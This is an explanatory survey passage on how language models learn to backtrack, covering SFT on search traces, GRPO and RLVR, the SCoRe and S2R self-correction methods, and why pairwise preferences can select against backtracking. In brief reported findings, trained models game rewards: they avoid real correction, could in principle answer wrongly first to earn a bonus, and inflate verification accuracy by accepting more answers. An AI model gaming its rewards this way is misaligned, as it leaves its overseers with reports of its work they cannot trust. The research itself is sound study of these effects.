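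The *backtracking models* learned from the traces of a depth-first search, a program that follows one route until it fails and then returns to the last choice it made. The *direct models* learned from only the correct path in each of those traces. At test time, each backtracking model wrote one trace of up to 4,096 tokens. Each direct model made n separate attempts at a problem, which counted as solved if any attempt was right (*best-of-n* sampling with a perfect checker).

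Qin and colleagues matched the two methods by computation instead of tokens, since a model does more work per token as the text grows. They estimate the cost of N answers of T tokens each as

$$N\cdot L\left(c\,T+d\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}\right)$$

where L is the number of layers, d is the number of activations per token, and c is the fixed cost of each token in one layer. The second term is the cost of attention, in which every token looks back at all the earlier ones. With the dimensions of the Countdown model, one trace of 4,096 tokens costs about as much as eleven answers of 512 tokens, although it is only eight times as long.

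At equal computation, the direct model did better on Countdown and the backtracking model did better on Sudoku. The researchers attribute this mainly to the depth of the search. A Countdown puzzle with four numbers takes three steps, while their Sudoku grids had 50 to 60 empty cells. Without backtracking, an attempt has to get every step right. If a model has a 50% chance of getting each of three steps right, one attempt in eight succeeds. With a 90% chance at each of 50 steps, only about one in 200 does. A model that backtracks can fix a wrong guess and keep the rest of its work.

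To test this explanation, the researchers joined two Countdown puzzles into one, so that the player had to reach an intermediate target first. The direct model's lead shrank, and in some cases the backtracking model did better. They also made Sudoku shallower by filling in ten more cells, which reduced the backtracking model's lead at 38 million parameters but gave no clear result at 17 million.

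The training traces were also better for Sudoku than for Countdown. The search program solved 98% of the Sudoku grids but only 57% of the Countdown puzzles, partly because its rule of thumb sometimes ruled out the correct path. A model that imitates the program is unlikely to beat it. Larger backtracking models did better on Sudoku, where they were still far below the program's success rate, but no better on Countdown.

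The comparison also favours the direct models when a checker is available, as it is for both puzzles. When the researchers replaced the checker with a majority vote, the direct Countdown model did about as well as with a single attempt. On tasks where answers are hard to check, a model that finds its own errors would have a larger advantage.

Yang and colleagues' success on Countdown fits these results. Their search is closer to best-of-n sampling than to one long trace, since it samples many short continuations and uses the backtrack token to check them.

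### Two faults in search traces

On Countdown, Qin and colleagues found that the backtracking model had learned to search like the search program and tended to make many mistakes on the same puzzles. The direct model solved most puzzles within ten attempts, but it did best on different puzzles. Because it was trained only on solutions, it could develop its own way of choosing steps. Training on a mixture of 32 search strategies improved the backtracking model, but it still didn't beat the direct one.

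The traces were also too wordy, spelling out every step of the search, including steps that the model could have worked out internally. The researchers removed the last step before each result and trained a new model on the shorter traces. The new model solved 124 of the 200 test puzzles, compared with 102 for the original, though it missed 19 that the original had solved. It roughly matched the direct model at equal computation.

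Reinforcement learning removed much of the disadvantage. The researchers trained both Countdown models further with GRPO, on the same puzzles as before. The backtracking model then solved nearly 70% of the test puzzles, more than the 57% the search program could solve, and its search looked less like the program's. The reward depended on the result, so the model no longer had to reproduce the traces.

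After reinforcement learning, the direct model solved just over 40% of puzzles at the first attempt, mostly ones it had previously solved at least once in 64 attempts. But its attempts had become so similar that making more of them added little. Training a model to imitate backtracking had looked like a poor choice on Countdown at first, but it gave that model more room to improve during reinforcement learning.

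### How many backtracks to show

*How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines how much backtracking examples should contain when their main purpose is to prepare a model for reinforcement learning. The team first applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on eight tasks, without training it on examples beforehand. This worked well on some tasks, raising accuracy on Countdown from 0.4% to 47.9%, but accuracy on Sudoku stayed at zero. The other tasks were geometry, rotating a coloured cube, logic puzzles about who lives in which house, sets of statements about each other's truth, finding rules in lists of numbers, and finding rules in rows of coloured cells (Arc 1D).

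They then collected correct traces from these trained models and used them for a short SFT stage, or *warm-up*, before applying reinforcement learning to the original model again. This improved the results on nearly every task. The warm-up was impossible on Sudoku because the model had never solved a grid, so there were no correct traces.

For three tasks, the researchers instead generated warm-up traces with a program, so they could set the exact number of backtracks. In each backtrack, the trace enters a wrong branch, returns to the last valid choice and continues from there. The table shows accuracy after warm-up and reinforcement learning.

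| Task | Backtracks per example | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arc 1D | 0 | **90.1%** | **94.1%** | **91.5%** |
| | 1 | 86.9% | 92.1% | 85.3% |
| | 2 | 86.1% | 89.3% | 87.2% |
| | 3 | 84.8% | 91.4% | 82.6% |
| Countdown | 0 | 38.9% | 38.6% | 37.6% |
| | 1 | **69.7%** | **59.4%** | **63.0%** |
| | 2 | 60.8% | 57.7% | 48.2% |
| | 3 | 32.4% | 31.4% | 44.4% |
| Sudoku | 0 | 14.4% | 11.8% | 9.6% |
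| | 1 | 0.0% | 20.8% | 23.4% |
| | 5 | **28.9%** | **32.1%** | 25.2% |
| | 10 | 0.0% | 28.0% | **26.9%** |

The best number of backtracks was zero for Arc 1D, one for Countdown, and five or ten for Sudoku. Cai and colleagues conclude that harder problems need more backtracking in the warm-up. The Countdown result is the most convincing, since one backtrack was best for all three models and for the newer Qwen3.5-2B. The general rule is based on only three tasks, and some of the Sudoku results reflect unstable training more than the ideal number of backtracks. For example, Qwen2.5-3B scored zero with one backtrack and with ten, but 28.9% with five.

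A warm-up on examples without backtracking can be worse than no warm-up. On Countdown, Qwen2.5-3B reached 38.9% when reinforcement learning followed a warm-up with no backtracks, compared with 47.9% after reinforcement learning alone. The examples probably taught the model to answer briefly, which left little searching for reinforcement learning to reward. Its answers averaged 109 tokens, compared with 796 when the warm-up examples had one backtrack. The 796-token average is much longer than the researchers' sample trace with one backtrack, so reinforcement learning seems to have extended the search well beyond what the examples showed.

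The Countdown figures also resemble Qin and colleagues' results after GRPO. In both studies, models that had learned from backtracking solved about 70% of puzzles when they gave one answer to each, and those that had learned from clean solutions solved about 40%.

Cai and colleagues also ran a small test outside puzzles. They had a larger model rewrite the worked solutions in the MATH dataset so that each contained an error and a recovery. After reinforcement learning, a 0.5-billion-parameter model warmed up on the rewritten solutions scored 25.7%, compared with 20.8% for one warmed up on the originals. The rewriting may have improved the solutions in other ways, so the backtracking might not account for the whole difference.

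### Whether the examples have to be right

Cai and colleagues also tried a warm-up on traces that ended in wrong answers. On every task except the one with statements about each other's truth, these models changed in the same direction after reinforcement learning as those trained on correct traces. On Countdown, Qwen2.5-7B scored 37.5% and 40.5% with the two kinds of warm-up. Gandhi and colleagues got a similar result by priming models with wrong solutions, as the next section describes.

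According to the researchers, the warm-up teaches the form of a reasoned answer, and reinforcement learning then corrects the content. If so, developers don't need a teacher that can solve the problems, which would help with tasks as hard as Sudoku is for a small model.

But one bad step can give an otherwise sensible trace a wrong answer, and these traces came from models that reinforcement learning had already improved. They were also short and, on most tasks, contained no backtracking. The test therefore doesn't show that a model could learn to backtrack from examples whose backtracks make no sense.

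Another of their tests shows that a model can learn the form of backtracking without learning to check its results against the question. The researchers took their best backtracking data and paired each question with the trace and answer from a different one. Reinforcement learning then produced almost no improvement. In one Countdown answer, the model wrote "Wait", went back to step 2, said that its new result matched the problem, and gave a final expression unrelated to its steps.

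If a model learns the form of backtracking more easily than its purpose, a warm-up will also teach it to backtrack unnecessarily. Keeping only examples with successful corrections may not help much, since Kang and colleagues found that training on a larger share of such examples did not make their models better at correcting their answers.

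## Reinforcing backtracking by rewarding correct answers

When a model is trained on written examples, the developer decides how much backtracking it sees. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) instead rewards correct answers, so backtracking becomes more common if it tends to lead to them.

### One GRPO update

GRPO, the method DeepSeek used for R1, samples a group of G rollouts for a question x and gives each a reward r, here 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It then converts the rewards into *advantages*:

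$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

Here r̄ is the group's average reward and σ_r is its standard deviation. Training moves the model's weights in the direction

$$\frac{\hat A_1 g_1+\hat A_2 g_2+\dots+\hat A_G g_G}{G}$$

Here g_i is the gradient of the log-probability of rollout i, which is the direction to change the weights to make that rollout more probable. The update therefore raises the probability of rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. Versions used in practice also limit the size of each update.

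Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the Countdown puzzle from the first section. Four backtrack, and three of those reach 75. Of the four that don't backtrack, one reaches 75. Half the attempts are right, so the average reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is also 0.5. A right answer gets (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1 and a wrong one gets −1.

| Rollouts | Number | Advantage of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
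| Backtrack, right | 3 | +1 | +3 |
| Backtrack, wrong | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Go straight through, right | 1 | +1 | +1 |
| Go straight through, wrong | 3 | −1 | −3 |

The backtracking rollouts net +2 and the others net −2. To see how this affects "Wait", suppose backtracking is a single choice that the model makes with probability q, controlled by one logit. Raising the logit slightly changes the log-probability of a backtracking rollout in proportion to 1 − q, and that of a straight one in proportion to −q. The total upward push on the logit is therefore 2(1 − q) + (−2)(−q) = 2, whatever q is, or 0.25 after dividing by eight. Both the successes of the backtracking rollouts and the failures of the straight ones contribute to it.

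The same arithmetic works for any feature of a rollout. If a share p of rollouts have the feature, and they succeed at rate α while the rest succeed at rate β, the average advantage of a rollout with the feature is

$$\frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma_r}$$

In the example, this is 0.5 × 0.5/0.5 = 0.5 per rollout, or +2 for the four rollouts. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu et al., 2026) proves a theorem of this form in which the feature is correct reasoning. GRPO makes correct reasoning more probable as long as it leads to right answers more often than faulty reasoning does, even though the program checks only the answer.

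In several of the studies above, traces with backtracking were right less often than traces without it. GRPO wouldn't necessarily suppress backtracking in those models. Averaged over many updates, it raises the probability of tokens that lead to correct answers more often than the alternatives at the same point in the text. If a model at a dead end succeeds 20% of the time after writing "Wait" and 5% of the time after continuing, GRPO makes "Wait" more likely there, even if rollouts that never reach a dead end succeed 90% of the time.

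### Needless backtracks in right answers

Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. Suppose only one of the three successful backtracks in the example was a real self-correction, in which the model abandoned 25 × 2. In the other two, the model had already reached 75, wrote "Wait", rechecked its sums and kept its answer. All three backtracks get an advantage of +1, and so does the dead end 25 × 2 = 50, because its rollout ended with the correct answer.

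A check that never affects whether the answer is right becomes more common only by chance, but nothing in the reward removes it either. Three rollouts reached 75 at the first try. Two then wrote "Wait" and one stopped, and all three were right. If the model writes "Wait" at this point half the time, these three rollouts give a push toward "Wait" of 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.5 = +0.5. In another group, one rollout might recheck and two might stop, which would give −0.5. Over many groups these pushes cancel, since the answer is right either way.

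Rewarding correct answers reinforces backtracking more consistently when checking affects whether the answer is right. A model often can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, and the same weights produce "Wait" in both cases, so an update that strengthens useful checks will also strengthen some useless ones. A length penalty would change this balance, and a later section describes the effects.

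Wen and colleagues found something similar with faulty reasoning. They reproduced DAPO, an open recipe that applies GRPO-style training to the base model Qwen2.5-32B, and had another model judge the reasoning. After 400 steps, the trained model answered most of the training questions correctly nearly every time. But on a typical one of those questions, the judge accepted the reasoning behind only about 70% of the right answers. Further training can't fix the reasoning behind the rest, because when every rollout in a group is right, each reward equals the average and all the advantages are zero.

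The same happens when every rollout in a group is wrong. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, call these *zero-advantage groups* and point out that they come from the hardest questions, where a model has the most to learn. Similarly, if a model never backtracks, its rollouts contain no successful backtracks to reinforce.

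### Qwen and Llama on Countdown

Gandhi and colleagues trained two base models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown for 250 steps of reinforcement learning. They used PPO, an older algorithm that resembles GRPO but estimates the expected reward with a second network instead of a group average. Both models started with similarly low accuracy, but around step 30 Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate. Qwen finished at about 60% accuracy and Llama at about 30%.

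To find out why, the researchers used GPT-4o-mini to count four behaviours: backtracking, verification, *subgoal setting* (aiming for an intermediate result first) and *backward chaining* (working from the target back to the given numbers). Before training, Qwen showed all four more often than both Llama and Llama-3.1-70B, a model over twenty times Qwen's size. The larger Llama generally showed these behaviours more often than the smaller one but still rarely backtracked. During training, Qwen's gains coincided with a rise in verification and backtracking, while Llama showed little of either throughout.

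Two models can differ in many ways besides these behaviours, so the researchers changed the behaviours directly. They *primed* each model with a short round of SFT before reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the examples, 1,000 for each style of solution. One style used all four behaviours, one used only backtracking, and three combined backtracking with one other behaviour. After priming with backtracking, both models improved substantially during reinforcement learning, and the primed Llama matched or beat Qwen.

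During reinforcement learning, models primed with all four behaviours began to use backtracking and verification more, and subgoal setting and backward chaining less. However, subgoal setting and backward chaining persisted when the priming examples combined them only with backtracking. They may have declined in the first case because verification worked better, not because they were useless.

Two control conditions tested whether longer answers alone would help. One used examples with an empty chain of thought, and the other filled the chain of thought with placeholder tokens to the same length as in the four-behaviour examples. Llama reached only 30–35% in these conditions, about the same as without priming. The empty examples also harmed Qwen, which stopped showing the behaviours it had started with. This resembles the Countdown result in *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, where a warm-up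 without backtracks was worse than no warm-up.

The most surprising control primed Llama with solutions that used all four behaviours but reached wrong answers. Llama did as well as it had after priming with correct solutions. Gandhi and colleagues conclude that the behaviours matter more than correctness. But the backtracking in these solutions may still have been sensible, as with the wrong-answer warm-up in the previous section. Since every style that worked included backtracking, the experiment also does not show whether verification alone would have been enough.

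Priming on Countdown might only have taught Llama to play Countdown, so the researchers tried to teach it the behaviours from general mathematical text. They sampled 200,000 documents from OpenWebMath and FineMath, two collections for training models in mathematics, and found that backtracking and verification were rare in both. They then made two sets of documents from OpenWebMath, one with the four behaviours and one with almost none. Qwen-2.5-32B rewrote both sets as questions, thoughts and answers, and each came to 8.3 million tokens.

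After further pretraining on the first set, Llama improved under reinforcement learning about as much as Qwen had, but after the second it improved little. The rewriting model had explicit instructions to include the behaviours in the first set, so the two sets differed in more than the documents' original content. But both had the same format and length, and neither was about Countdown. This is good evidence that the behaviours themselves made reinforcement learning work better, at least for one small model and one puzzle. It also suggests that an internal direction like the one Ward and colleagues found in a base model isn't enough for this improvement if the behaviour seldom appears in rollouts.

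### A proof about leaving dead ends

In *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models*, Wei and Kim (2026) explain mathematically why reinforcement learning might teach backtracking when clean examples don't. They model a chain of thought as a walk through a simple maze. The start leads to a fork with W branches. Each branch is a row of K "diamonds", each made of two points joined by L parallel edges. Each branch ends in a leaf, and one leaf is the target.

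The model that walks the maze is far simpler than a language model. It chooses each edge based only on the last edge it took and its direction of travel, with no information about which leaf is the target. After pretraining, it is equally likely to take any available edge. When it has just crossed a diamond forwards, one edge leads on and L lead back, so it continues forwards with probability 1/(L + 1).

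SFT trains this model on shortest paths from the start to a leaf. These paths only go forwards, so the probability of continuing forwards approaches 1 everywhere, and SFT doesn't change what the model does when it faces backwards.

This makes a wrong branch very hard to leave. The model runs straight to the leaf and has to turn back. At each diamond it must cross backwards, with probability L/(L + 1), and then keep going towards the fork instead of crossing again, with probability 1/(L + 1). If it turns round, it runs all the way to the leaf and starts over. With L = 5, it gets past one diamond with probability 5/36, and past three in a row about once in 373 tries.

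In RLVR, the model learns from its own walks, which include dead ends. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the target, minus a penalty for each step. Wei and Kim prove that the probabilities of continuing forwards and of continuing backwards all approach 1. The trained model still goes down wrong branches, but it returns directly to the fork after each one.

The table shows how the expected number of steps grows with the size of the maze. The last column gives the expected number when a program stops the model from taking the same edge twice in the same direction.

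| Training | Steps to the target | With a record of visited edges |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on shortest paths | W × Lᴷ | W × K × L |
| RLVR | W × K | W × K |
| SFT on traces from the RLVR model | W × K | not analysed |

The difference between the first two rows is exponential in K, the depth of a branch. It is slightly larger than the formula gives, because each diamond multiplies the number of tries by (L + 1)²/L, which is 7.2 for L = 5. In a simulation with 15 branches, 15 diamonds per branch and L = 5, the RLVR model settled at 900 steps. An SFT model in the same maze would need about seven trillion tries to leave one wrong branch.

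At the start of this simulation, backward steps briefly became less likely in the middle of the branches. Early in training, a model facing backwards there may have turned round for no reason, in which case it should turn again. Once the model reliably goes forwards, it faces backwards only after reaching a wrong leaf. It therefore learns to retreat properly only after it has mostly stopped turning back unnecessarily.

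The third row of the table qualifies the title's claim about RLVR and SFT, because SFT works just as well as RLVR when it uses traces from the RLVR model, dead ends included. The important difference is in the data, as the previous section's comparison of clean and corrected solutions would suggest. The last column also supports this, because a simple memory removes the exponential part of the difference without any training.

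The proof depends on several strong assumptions:

- Pretraining has converged on an even choice among the available edges.
- Training uses the exact average over all possible walks, and only the sign of each gradient, so even very rare situations produce learning at full speed. GRPO has to work from a handful of rollouts.
- A walk continues until it reaches the target, so every walk eventually earns the reward of 1. Only the penalty for length distinguishes a good walk from a bad one.

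Because of the last assumption, rewarding correct answers would teach this model nothing without the penalty. Wei and Kim expect a fixed limit on the number of steps to have the same effect as the penalty, but they don't prove it. The theorem also doesn't cover how a model recognises a dead end, only how it retreats from a known one. Errors are easy to detect in the maze because the only way out of a leaf is back, but a language model that has written 25 × 2 = 50 gets no such signal.

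### New abilities or more frequent ones

Even before post-training, Wei and Kim's model can reach any leaf if it moves around the tree for long enough. RLVR helps it get there faster. Researchers disagree about whether RLVR does anything more than this for language models.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, started the dispute by giving base models many attempts per problem. Their measure is *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, then

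$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

Ordinary accuracy is pass@1. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 10% of the time, and after training solves one 90% of the time and the other never. Its pass@1 rises from 10% to 45%, but its pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. RLVR models did better than their base models with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead with 128 attempts. In one training run, pass@1 on the training questions rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell steadily.

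Yue and colleagues also found that base models could solve nearly every AIME 2024 problem that their RLVR-trained versions could. The base model also assigned the RLVR model's answers a fairly high probability, though this test covered only two problems. By contrast, a Qwen model distilled from R1 beat its base model at every k, which the researchers attribute to new reasoning patterns from the teacher.

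A base model might, however, reach a right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses per problem would include the right answer for about 64% of the problems. Wen and colleagues therefore use a measure they call *CoT-Pass@K*, which counts an attempt only if both its answer and its reasoning are right. To check the reasoning, they had an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 judge each attempt several times.

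Qwen2.5-32B caught up with its RLVR version on ordinary pass@k, as Yue and colleagues had found. But on the stricter measure, the RLVR version stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. Its lead was smaller on two easier benchmarks, and it showed no improvement on Minerva. RLVR also raised ordinary pass@k for two models in programming, where passing all the tests by luck is very unlikely. Both had started from a model distilled from R1, so this isn't evidence about base models.

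Yue and colleagues had anticipated the problem of guessing and checked some answers by hand. Of the six hardest AIME 2024 problems that the base model solved, five had at least one answer with correct reasoning. This check is reliable but covers very few problems. Wen and colleagues covered many more by using a judge model, which is less reliable and may be harsher on a base model's untidy writing. They acknowledge that relying on a judge model is a key limitation, but they also inspected cases by hand in which it rejected the reasoning behind every right answer, and agreed that the errors were serious.

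Later work explains how both sides could be partly right. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, point out that a model that solves a problem once in eight rollouts would almost certainly solve it at least once in 256. More training on that problem can't raise its pass@256, but it makes the model's attempts more alike. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for 20 epochs, the last 15 epochs raised pass@1 on two hard benchmarks from only 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

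During this training, the model learned to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number. When the researchers updated the model only on problems with no successes in eight rollouts, its pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's. Because there were no successes to reinforce, this must have worked by making the failed attempts less likely. GRPO would not do this, since it assigns zero advantage to every attempt when all of them fail.

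In each of three rounds, Cai, Fang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to about 20 problems at the edge of its ability, then applied GRPO. The teacher's instructions asked for self-reflection and for several approaches to each problem. Average pass@256 rose 9.8 points above the base models', whereas it fell 0.5 points after ordinary RLVR. Distillation and reinforcement learning both contributed, so the gain doesn't show that RLVR can find new solutions unaided.

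A new ability can also be hard to distinguish from an existing one that succeeds more often. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR creates new abilities by making individual steps more reliable. If a solution takes 20 steps and each succeeds 70% of the time, about one attempt in 1,250 succeeds, so 256 attempts would usually all fail. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, more than a third of attempts succeed.

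Most of the evidence suggests that reinforcement learning makes models backtrack more often rather than teaching them to do it for the first time. Liu and colleagues found "wait" in the output of DeepSeek's base model before reinforcement learning. Gandhi and colleagues found that Llama, which rarely backtracked, gained little from reinforcement learning until they taught it to backtrack. Yue and colleagues read base models' correct answers to the hardest AIME 2024 questions and found that many were long and reflective. But getting those answers took 2,048 attempts per question and a way to tell which were right. A model that backtracks regularly can try and reject some wrong approaches within a single answer, which is more useful to someone who asks only once.

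### Rewarding the correction itself

Ordinary RLVR rewards correct answers, so it strengthens backtracking only as a by-product. Before R1 appeared, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues tried to reward correction directly in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Their method, SCoRe, gives a model two attempts. After the first, they tell the model that there might be an error and ask for a revised solution. They call this intrinsic correction because nobody tells the model whether its first answer was right, although the correction still depends on a prompt.

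Without training, revising lowered Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy on MATH problems from 52.6% to 41.4%. Revising raised accuracy by at most 0.4 points after SFT on the model's own successful corrections, and by at most 1.8 points after SFT on wrong answers that the researchers had paired with right ones. Both kinds of training mostly taught the model to leave its answers unchanged. Training on the pairs also taught it to correct the base model's mistakes better than the new mistakes it made after training.

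Reinforcement learning on the second attempt failed in a similar way. Both attempts improved, but the difference between them didn't grow. On the training problems, a model can earn full reward either by correcting a wrong first answer or by answering correctly the first time and changing nothing, and the models learned to do the latter.

SCoRe tries to prevent this in two stages. In the first, it rewards the second attempt while a strong KL penalty keeps the first close to the base model's, so the model can't succeed just by answering better at once. In the second stage it rewards both attempts and adds a bonus to the second:

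$$\alpha\,(r_2-r_1)$$

Here r₁ and r₂ are the rewards for the two attempts, and α is ideally above 1. Changing a wrong answer to a right one adds α to the reward, changing a right answer to a wrong one subtracts α, and leaving the result unchanged adds nothing. The total reward over both attempts is therefore higher for a wrong answer followed by a right one than for two right ones, so a model could in principle increase its reward by answering wrongly at first. That doesn't seem to have happened, since accuracy on the first attempt rose to 60.0%.

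Accuracy on the second attempt was 64.4%, so revising now added 4.4 points instead of subtracting 11.2. Nearly all of this 15.6-point change came from the model replacing fewer right answers with wrong ones, which it did on 1.4% of problems, down from 15.8%. The share of problems that went from wrong to right rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark, the gains from correction were larger, and 15.2% of problems went from wrong to right. Leaving out either the first stage or the bonus roughly halved the benefit of revising on MATH.

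Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *S2R*, moved the correction into a single chain of thought. Their models alternate between solving and verifying, trying again if they find an error and stopping if they accept the answer. This format rules out the repeated rechecking of settled answers that reasoning models often do.

Training begins with SFT on 3,000 to 4,600 examples built from the model's own failed attempts. Examples for harder problems include more failures. The loss excludes the failed attempts, as in the masking described earlier. The model then goes through one of two versions of reinforcement learning. *Outcome-level* training gives a reward of +1 or −1 to the last solution only. *Process-level* training gives +1 or −1 to every solution and every verification, and the reward for a verification depends on whether its verdict was right. It compares each step only with steps that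 followed the same sequence of successes and failures.

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, most of the improvement on MATH500 came from SFT, which raised accuracy from 51.0% to 81.6%. Outcome-level training brought it to 84.4% and process-level training to 83.4%. SFT on the same number of long traces from another reasoning model had reached 80.2%, so the special format was only slightly better than ordinary distillation. Reinforcement learning made more difference to the corrections themselves:

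| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | After SFT | Outcome-level | Process-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong first answers that became right | 6.5% | 13.6% | 12.2% |
| Right first answers that became wrong | 2.0% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Verdicts that were right | 61.6% | 66.5% | 74.6% |
| Wrong answers that verification caught | 66.8% | 70.1% | 64.8% |

Process-level training produced the most accurate verdicts but caught slightly fewer errors than SFT alone. When most answers are right, a model can make its verdicts more accurate by accepting more answers. Outcome-level training, which rewards only the final answer, avoids this because the model gets no reward when it misses an error. This advantage didn't carry over to Qwen2-7B-Instruct, which is weaker at mathematics. Outcome-level training left the share of wrong answers it corrected at about 20%, while process-level training raised it to 22%.

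After reinforcement learning, the weakest of the three models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, also matched its backtracking more closely to the difficulty of the problem. Its average number of attempts per answer fell from 3.3 to 2.2 on the easiest MATH500 problems and rose from 4.1 to 5.3 on the hardest. Ordinary RLVR with only outcome rewards gives a model no incentive to make this adjustment once its answers are right, but in S2R a needless rejection leads to another attempt, which may be wrong.

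## Why pairwise preferences can select against backtracking

Developers need human feedback for tasks like writing a travel plan or a research report, because a program can't judge the quality of the result the way it can check the answer to a Countdown puzzle. They often collect this feedback as preference data. Zhao and colleagues argue that such data can train a model to stop backtracking even when backtracking would make its answers better on average. A comparison records which answer is better but not by how much, so a strategy that makes most answers slightly worse and a few much better will lose most comparisons.

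Zhao and colleagues' argument assumes that the labeller is always right and will compare any number of answers, including new ones that the model writes during training. If the argument is correct, fresh data would not be enough to fix RLHF's weakness at reasoning. Researchers often blame that weakness on data collected in advance, which matches the model's output less and less as training changes it.

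### Post-training as a choice of strategy

Zhao and colleagues treat a pretrained model as a set S of *strategies* for answering questions, which they call circuits. One strategy might answer directly and another might backtrack. Post-training adds no strategies and only changes which one the model uses for each question. The model makes this choice in two steps:

1. It turns the question into an internal representation.
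2. It picks a strategy based on that representation, possibly at random.

The developer wants the highest average *utility*, a number for how good an answer is once correctness, readability and everything else count.

The model has far fewer representations than there are questions, so many questions share one and the model uses the same strategy on all of them. Two puzzles may look alike even though only one has a trap. If the model could distinguish the puzzles with traps in advance, it would backtrack only on those, and preference data would be sufficient, because training would only need to identify the better strategy for each question. The difficulty arises when the model has to use one strategy for a mixture of questions.

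The researchers support this picture by noting that distillation works even with wrong traces, that reinforcement learning on a single example can work well, and that base models already show reasoning behaviours. It is still disputed whether reinforcement learning only makes existing abilities more frequent, as described in the previous section. If training can also create strategies, the picture is incomplete, but the model still has to choose among the strategies it has.

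### Counting wins instead of value

The researchers illustrate the problem with three questions that the model can't distinguish and three strategies. With convenient numbers, the example looks like this:

| Strategy | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Total utility | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 + 2 + 0 = 4 |
| Backtracking | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 |
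| Third strategy | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 + 0 + 2 = 2 |

The last column uses the *Borda count*, a voting rule in which voters rank the candidates. With three candidates, a voter's first choice gets two points, the second gets one and the last gets none. The questions are the voters and the strategies are the candidates. The direct strategy wins, although backtracking has 30% more total utility. Backtracking is a *compromise candidate*, which does fairly well on every question but ranks first on none.

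The Borda count matters because ordinary RLHF behaves like it. Developers usually fit a reward model on the assumption that a labeller prefers answer a to answer b with probability

$$P(a\succ b)=\frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)}+e^{r(b)}}$$

where r is the reward model's score. This is the *Bradley–Terry model*. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied what happens when the labels depend on something that the reward model can't see. They proved that the fitted scores then rank answers by how often each one beats the others on average, which is the Borda ranking. The proof assumes unlimited data, evenly sampled pairs and a reward model that can represent any set of scores.

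In one example, a chatbot advises school students on applying to college. Most users come from richer families and slightly prefer answers that leave out Pell Grants, a form of aid for students on low incomes. A few users badly need the information. Training on everyone's preferences teaches the chatbot to leave it out, even though including it would do more good in total.

The hidden factor in that case is the user's income. In Zhao and colleagues' example it is the question, which a real reward model gets as input. This doesn't help, because even a perfect labeller only ranks the answers to each question, and the ranking doesn't show how much is at stake. With the usual small penalty on extreme scores, the reward model therefore learns the same three scores for every question, say +1 for the best answer, 0 for the middle one and −1 for the worst. If the language model must use one strategy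 throughout, the direct strategy scores 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, backtracking scores 0 and the third strategy scores −1.

A different voting rule wouldn't help either. The survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) criticises the Borda count because it can reject a candidate that beats every other candidate head-to-head. In this example, the direct strategy beats each of the others head-to-head on two questions out of three, so a majority rule would choose it too.

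Siththaranjan and colleagues also note that the Borda ranking agrees with average utility when every option's utility varies around its own average in the same way. A robust strategy breaks this condition almost by definition, because its utility varies less. Backtracking's utility stays between 0.8 and 0.9, while the direct strategy's varies between 0 and 1.

Preference data is not always wrong to reject backtracking, however. Take only the direct and backtracking strategies, and let f be the share of questions on which the direct one fails. With the numbers above, backtracking gains 0.8 on those questions and loses 0.1 on the rest, so it is better on average if

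$$0.8f>0.1(1-f)$$

Backtracking is the better strategy when f is above 11%, but it wins most of the comparisons only when f is above 50%. When f is between 11% and 50%, perfect preferences therefore select the direct strategy even though it is worse. Below 11%, the direct strategy is better, and they correctly select it.

### How large the loss can be

Voting theorists measure this kind of loss as *distortion*:

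$$\text{distortion}=\frac{\text{average utility of the best available choice}}{\text{average utility of the actual choice}}$$

In the example, the distortion is 2.6/2 = 1.3. Zhao and colleagues prove that it can be much larger. For any pretrained model and any training method that uses only perfect preferences, there is some utility function for which the distortion is at least a constant times √|S|, where |S| is the number of strategies. The theorem assumes that there are far more questions than strategies or representations, and that the model can learn only a limited number of ways of representing questions. It holds even if the strategies' utilities add up to 1 on every question.

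The proof constructs a goal that the training method is bound to miss. With 100 strategies, it works roughly like this:

1. Divide the questions into ten groups so that every representation the model might learn contains a nearly equal mix of them. A random division can achieve this when questions far outnumber representations.
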